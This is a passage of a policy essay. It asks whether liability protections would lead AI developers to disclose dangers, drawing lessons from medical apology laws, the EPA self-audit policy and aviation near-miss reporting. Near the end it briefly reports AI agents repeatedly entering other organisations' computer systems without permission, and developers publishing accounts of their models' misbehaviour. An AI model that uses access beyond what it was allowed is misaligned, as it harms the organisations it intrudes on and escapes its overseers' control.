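Fear of lawsuits doesn't fully explain silence either. Benjamin and Gallagher say in their March 2026 editorial, *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, that 25 years of effort have shown how hard it is to make honesty routine in hospitals. People play down what went wrong, make excuses and hope the matter will go away. Engineers at an AI company probably do the same, and probably would even if nobody could sue them.

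### Laws that protect apologies

Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case but still let them sue. Congress gave similar protection to companies' statements about the year 2000 computer problem.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), used a national insurer's records covering 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty over eight years. Among doctors who regularly performed surgery, apology laws made no substantial difference to the chance of a claim or the average payment. Among doctors who did not, the laws left the number of claims unchanged but made each claim 46 percent more likely to become a lawsuit, according to Vanderbilt University, where two of the researchers work. Payments to these doctors' patients more than doubled.

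The researchers think the difference depends on what patients already know. A patient with a surgical sponge left inside her knows that somebody made a mistake, but a patient whose illness gets worse may blame bad luck until the doctor apologises for missing a symptom. Although the law keeps the apology out of court, the patient still knows about the missed symptom.

This is a problem for a law that would protect system cards in the same way. Someone who loses money in a cyberattack may have no idea that a particular model helped the attacker. If the developer discloses this, the victim knows whom to sue and can look for other evidence. A company could therefore face more lawsuits even if its disclosure were inadmissible in court. Some of those lawsuits would come from injured people who deserved compensation and would otherwise have received none, but the additional lawsuits would make the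 law less effective at persuading companies to disclose.

The evidence on apology laws is also mixed. An earlier study by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that malpractice payments were $32,342, or 13 percent, lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. The study covered many specialties, but its national database includes only cases that ended in a payment on a doctor's behalf. McMichael and his colleagues had fuller records from a single specialty. Neither study shows whether the laws made doctors apologise more often. Most apology laws protect only expressions of sympathy, according to Vanderbilt University, so a doctor's explanation of what went wrong may still be used as evidence.

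### Factories that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rewards companies for reporting their own violations. Under its audit policy, which dates from 1995, a company that finds a violation through regular checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If it found the violation by chance, it can still get 75 percent off that part.

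Under its policy, the EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, and it doesn't stop injured neighbours from suing. SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected companies from victims' claims when the harm was very large.

*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examined which facilities reported violations under the policy. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Each side of the debate about AI can find some support here, since both immunity and the fear of enforcement seem to have encouraged disclosure.

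In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that reported their own violations and promised to monitor their own operations later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. These companies may already have been trying to improve, so self-reporting and monitoring may not explain all of the improvement. In a 2010 study of American facilities under the Clean Air Act, they found that companies were more likely to keep such promises when regulators watched them closely, and that companies with poor records were less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional deterrence.

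A company can also report its small violations and keep quiet about the large ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared the violations that companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The self-reported violations were usually minor, and they were more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve pollution. An AI developer with the same incentives might publish many reports about rude chatbot answers but withhold a report that its model could help someone make nerve agents.

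### Pilots who report near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for much the same reason. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such incidents. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, then shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within 10 days, the FAA will normally impose no fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations,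 and it doesn't stop injured passengers from suing an airline.

People have since sent in about two million reports, so many aviation workers clearly find the arrangement attractive. Nobody can cleanly measure how many accidents it has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The reports also don't show how common a danger is, because people choose what to report.

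The FAA's separate programme for companies shows how a reporting scheme can fail. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 of its planes. It could avoid a fine if it had stopped the violation, and it told the FAA that it had. But it kept flying passengers on the unchecked planes for several more days, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. The disclosure nearly protected Southwest from a fine, but two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and the airline eventually paid a $7.5 million penalty.

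### What carries over to critical AI risks

The Michigan hospital told individual patients about their own care, factories reported to a regulator, and pilots reported to NASA in confidence. None of these programmes warned the public about a danger before it hurt anyone, so the results apply more directly to developers' private reports to officials than to public system cards.

Hospitals and airlines also deal with frequent, mostly small problems. The Michigan hospital received dozens of claims a year, so it could see within a few years whether honesty was costing it money. A developer that disclosed a danger and was later sued over a pandemic would get no chance to improve its policy. It also couldn't offer the victims a quick settlement, as the Massachusetts hospitals did, with a median payment of $75,000.

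Outsiders can find many of the problems in these other fields. EPA inspectors can visit a factory, and air traffic controllers may notice a plane at the wrong altitude. Companies know they may be caught, so the offer of a smaller penalty is worth accepting. But if an AI developer's test shows that its model can help design a pathogen, outsiders may never learn about the test. Independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, could make offers of leniency more effective by making concealment riskier.

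In one respect, heavier liability is easier to justify for AI than for medicine, where doctors can reasonably fear lawsuits from patients who got worse despite good care. In comments on the draft of California's expert report on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025), *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that excessive litigation is a particular worry in healthcare because injuries are common even when nobody was careless. They are least worried about it for extreme AI risks, because the event that triggers liability would be rare and clear. An engineered pandemic would be rare, but it might be hard to prove which model contributed to it. Weil and Arnold also think greater transparency and liability would reinforce each other.

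AI companies' own behaviour offers only weak evidence on this question. OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing accounts of their models' misbehaviour in 2026 without any immunity, even as lawsuits against OpenAI accumulated, so fear of liability doesn't silence developers completely. But California's disclosure law took effect the same year, and journalists and outside researchers had begun to find incidents independently. Outsiders can't tell what the companies would have published without those pressures, or what they left out. Researchers could check whether OpenAI's reports become vaguer now that California's attorney general has quoted the company's warnings in his lawsuit.

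The aviation model fits one kind of AI incident fairly well, in which agents enter other organisations' computer systems without permission. This has happened repeatedly, mostly with little measurable harm. If developers could report these incidents promptly to an agency that had no power to punish them, and avoid fines for accidental violations, other developers could learn from the reports before something worse happened. Developers would still need to tell the affected organisations directly, and anyone injured could still sue.

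Reduced penalties are less effective at getting companies to disclose a test result about biological weapons. The result may be a single finding that only one company has, and a company might prefer never to run the test. Reduced penalties won't persuade it to report something it doesn't know. The government would have to require the test or give outside experts enough access to run it themselves.
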